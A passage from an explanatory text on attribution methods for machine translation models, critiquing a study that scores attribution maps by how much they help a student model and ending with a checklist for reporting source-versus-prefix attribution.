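Value zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the other vectors change. Layer gradient × activation is gradient × input applied to a hidden layer, here the last layer of the encoder. DeepLIFT compares the model's response with its response to a reference input, and GradientSHAP averages gradients between the input and random baselines.

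The ranking was fairly stable across languages, and the effect of adding a map to the student's attention depended on the map's values. In a version of the test with human translations as targets, random maps lowered the score by 2 to 3 points and nearly diagonal maps lowered it by 3 to 4.

But a high score doesn't mean that a map is faithful. The researchers computed each map from the translation that the student had to predict, so the map can reveal some information about the translation's length and word order. They suggest that maps work well in the encoder because this makes information about later target words available to the whole sequence. A map may therefore score higher because it reveals more of the translation. A useful control would be a map from a word-alignment program that doesn't use the teacher. If that map helped the student just as much, the improvement wouldn't show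 that a map reflects the teacher's internal process.

The test may also favour attention-like maps because the student uses attention. The researchers trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the maps. The methods whose top three source words this transformer recovered best also scored highest in the translation test, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. The methods also used different layers, so the ranking partly reflects the choice of layer. When mBART was the teacher, attention weights lowered the German results with three of the four ways of adding the map, because the weights were concentrated on the last source token.

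A more basic limit is that the study doesn't test the split between source and prefix, because it used no target-side scores and rescaled each target word's source scores to run from 0 to 1. Source scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so do scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0. A student can't learn from these maps whether the source share was high or low, so the test evaluates only the pattern within the source.

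### What to report

Readers can't interpret a source share without knowing how the analyst calculated it. The example column below describes an imagined analysis of the Dutch sentence.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The method, the layers it covers and how it turns vectors into scores | Gradient × input at the embeddings, with absolute values added up |
| Score explained | Logit, probability or log-probability, and the alternative word if there is one | Log-probability of *haar* minus that of *zijn* |
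| Boundary | Which tokens count as source and which as prefix | Five English words as source, *De leraar verliest* as prefix |
| Special tokens | Whether the total includes language codes, end markers and the first token | Included in the total, but listed separately |
| Normalisation | Which scores add up to one, and the totals before scaling | Source, prefix and special tokens add up to one, with raw totals given |
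| Origin of the prefix | Who or what wrote it, with each forced token's probability and rank | Written by the model, with *haar* supplied as the alternative |

If the analyst ran a deletion or replacement test, the report should also give the number of tokens changed on each side, any replacements used, and the size of the drop when random tokens were changed instead. If the model wrote a new response during the test, the report should include how the analyst compared it with the original.
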